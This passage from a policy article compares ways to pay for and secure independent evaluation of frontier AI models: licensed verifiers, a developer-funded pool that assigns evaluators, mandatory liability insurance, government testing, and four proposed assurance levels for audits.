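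For now, federal policy on outside evaluation rests mostly on a voluntary accord between leading developers and the Trump administration. Kalkar and colleagues say the accord endorses the existing arrangement, in which developers choose and pay for their own evaluations. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives evaluators no legal right to enter a company or stay there.

### Developers hire a licensed verifier

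The best-known version of the IVO model is "regulatory markets", from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. The government chooses the outcomes it wants, such as a low risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, and licenses private organizations to work out how to check for them. Developers choose among the licensed organizations and pay for the work, and the government can revoke the license of one that does it badly. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned a related idea into model legislation and promoted Connecticut's pilot.

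Supporters argue that legislators know less about AI than the companies do and that detailed legislation will soon be out of date. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push those verifiers to improve their tests.

Because developers are the customers, verifiers could end up competing to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. Kalkar and colleagues compare this risk with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating for its mortgage securities could try another rating agency.

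Supporters can reply that the rating agencies' regulators were weak, and that an IVO would protect its license because it couldn't operate without one. That reply holds only if the government checks IVOs well. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body review a random selection of each IVO's work, along with its most important evaluations and any that attract credible complaints. An IVO with serious or repeated failures would get no new work until the body had reviewed its license. They would also ban IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, because a verifier might be lenient with a client that buys more profitable services.

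These measures would make leniency riskier, but the oversight body would need people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Evaluators already compete with developers for those people.

### A common fund assigns and pays evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues would remove the choice of evaluator from developers altogether. Their plan works like this:

1. A law makes developers pay fees in advance. The fee depends on how much there is to evaluate and how complex the work is.
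2. An oversight body decides which organizations qualify as IVOs. A separately governed administrator collects the fees and runs the fund.
3. IVOs bid for each evaluation by submitting a plan, which names the version of the system, the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
4. A committee removes inadequate bids, compares the prices of the rest, and spreads the work among qualified IVOs. The developer can object to an IVO that has a documented conflict or lacks the right skills, but can't pick a different one.
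5. The administrator pays the IVO for completing stages of the work and doesn't see the findings.
6. The developer and the oversight body receive the full report. The public receives a statement of the result and its limits.

The IVO would have to pre-register its testing plan and explain any later changes. Part of the fund would pay for other teams to repeat evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block this. If a developer refused to hand over evidence, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't earn a pass by withholding records.

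Kalkar and colleagues offer two main American models. Public companies and securities brokers must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that oversees auditors under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Drug companies have paid fees toward the FDA's reviews since 1992.

Both show that a government can make an industry pay for its own oversight, but they aren't precedents for the fourth step. American companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors, and drug companies still fund most trials of their own drugs. The Gujarat experiment is a closer precedent because it assigned auditors at random and paid them centrally, though it also made other changes, and a pollution audit is much simpler than an AI evaluation.

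Tech Policy Press published a simpler plan in 2025. Developers would voluntarily pay about 0.05% of what they invest in equipment and facilities for general-purpose AI. At the time, the leading companies were investing between $19 billion and $100 billion each:

*0.05% × $19 billion = $9.5 million*

*0.05% × $100 billion = $50 million*

The plan compares these sums with what large American companies typically pay their auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the evaluators, and move them to a different developer after a set period.

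The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, would provide the initial funding. This would be much quicker than passing a law, but a developer that disliked a finding could stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

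A mandatory fund would solve that problem, but if a single committee assigned most of the work, its views about which risks matter could shape the whole field. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators already share too many assumptions with one another and with developers' staff. A committee drawn from these same groups might keep funding the same kinds of tests, making it more likely that every evaluator misses the same problem.

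Under the plan, committee members would serve fixed terms, disclose conflicts of interest and step aside from decisions where they have one, all under public rules. The fund would also give grants to new evaluators. These measures should help, and a public committee's bad decision is at least easier to see and challenge than a developer's private choice. But most of the institutions in the plan don't exist yet, and Kalkar and colleagues say that building them is as much a part of the job as approving IVOs.

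### Insurers risk their own money

AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead of hiring certifiers. The developer would choose an insurer, which would assess the developer's models to set the premium. An insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay for the harm.

Suppose a law requires a developer to carry $1 billion of insurance. The insurer's evaluators put the chance of a claim for the full amount at 0.1% a year, so the expected cost is $1 million:

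*0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million*

If the true chance is 1%, the expected cost is $10 million. An insurer that charged about $1 million would lose roughly $9 million a year on average, while an auditor that made the same mistake would keep its fee.

Inspection and insurance have been combined before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, part of a network of organizations that now inspect cars, medical devices and much else.

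Boilers exploded often enough for people to learn what made them dangerous, and each explosion was local. An AI disaster could be far larger than any policy. If it caused $50 billion of damage and the insurer owed at most $1 billion, the insurer would bear only 2% of the loss:

*$1 billion ÷ $50 billion = 2%*

The insurer would then have little reason to care whether an accident cost $1 billion or $50 billion. It might also collect premiums for years before anyone discovered it had priced the risk badly. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests about excluding AI risks from their policies, which suggests that some insurers are reluctant to cover AI at all.

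A defender of insurance could answer that losing $1 billion would still hurt an insurer far more than losing a client would hurt an auditor, and that the tests needed to predict a $1 billion accident would often reveal worse dangers too. This argument is persuasive for harms that happen fairly often, such as AI agents damaging a customer's systems, but much weaker for disasters that have never happened, because insurers have no past claims to learn from.

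Insurance also works only if courts hold developers responsible for the harm. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which would give insurers a liability to cover. Even then, an insurer could keep its evaluation secret. The premium might reflect the danger accurately, but the public would have to infer the danger from it.

### Government staff do the testing

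A government could also test the models itself. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A separate bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Taxes or mandatory fees could fund government testing, and the developer would have no say in who does it.

Government testers could have a legal right to see the model and the authority to stop its release. Private evaluators, including those embedded at OpenAI, lack both powers.

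Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise and staff or act quickly enough, and they prefer a system of private auditors. Government salary limits make expertise harder to get, because an AI company can offer an evaluator far more money. A change of government can also quickly change a testing body's priorities, as the British and American institutes' new names and duties suggest.

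The hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that a government can hire good evaluators, at least in small numbers. A government can also hire private evaluators as contractors while keeping its legal powers, as NASA does for most of its software checking.

Political pressure is harder to deal with, and a law that gave officials power over releases would make control of the testing body more valuable. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing IVOs could sit outside government. But a private body can't force a developer to give it access unless a law lets it, so the main choice is how far to separate the testers from politicians.

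### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how confident readers should be in an audit's result. The levels measure how much the auditor examines and how much it has to take on trust. They differ from Charnock and colleagues' three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator can see.

At **AAL-1**, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the highest level that AI audits had reached by January 2026, and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At **AAL-2**, the auditor must have access to more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and look more broadly at risks across the company. They recommend this level as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

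In their view, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. At AAL-4, the top level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. METR could not rule it out when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, because it had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had removed anything from the transcripts.

The embedded assessments that began later in 2026 have some features of AAL-2, such as access to internal tools and unreleased models. Whether they reach that level depends on how much of the company the evaluators can examine. OpenAI's four evaluators each have a narrow assignment, so it would be hard to argue that any of them is assessing the whole company.

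A high assurance level wouldn't make an auditor financially independent, since a developer could still pay for a very thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend separate protections: standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favorable auditor, waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, and an official body modeled on the PCAOB to audit the auditors. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

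One proposal would make audit findings expire automatically when the facts behind them change, which would be difficult under a yearly schedule like Illinois's. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so about six could come out between audits. An audit of a company's safety procedures may stay accurate for a year, but a finding about what its best model can do probably won't.
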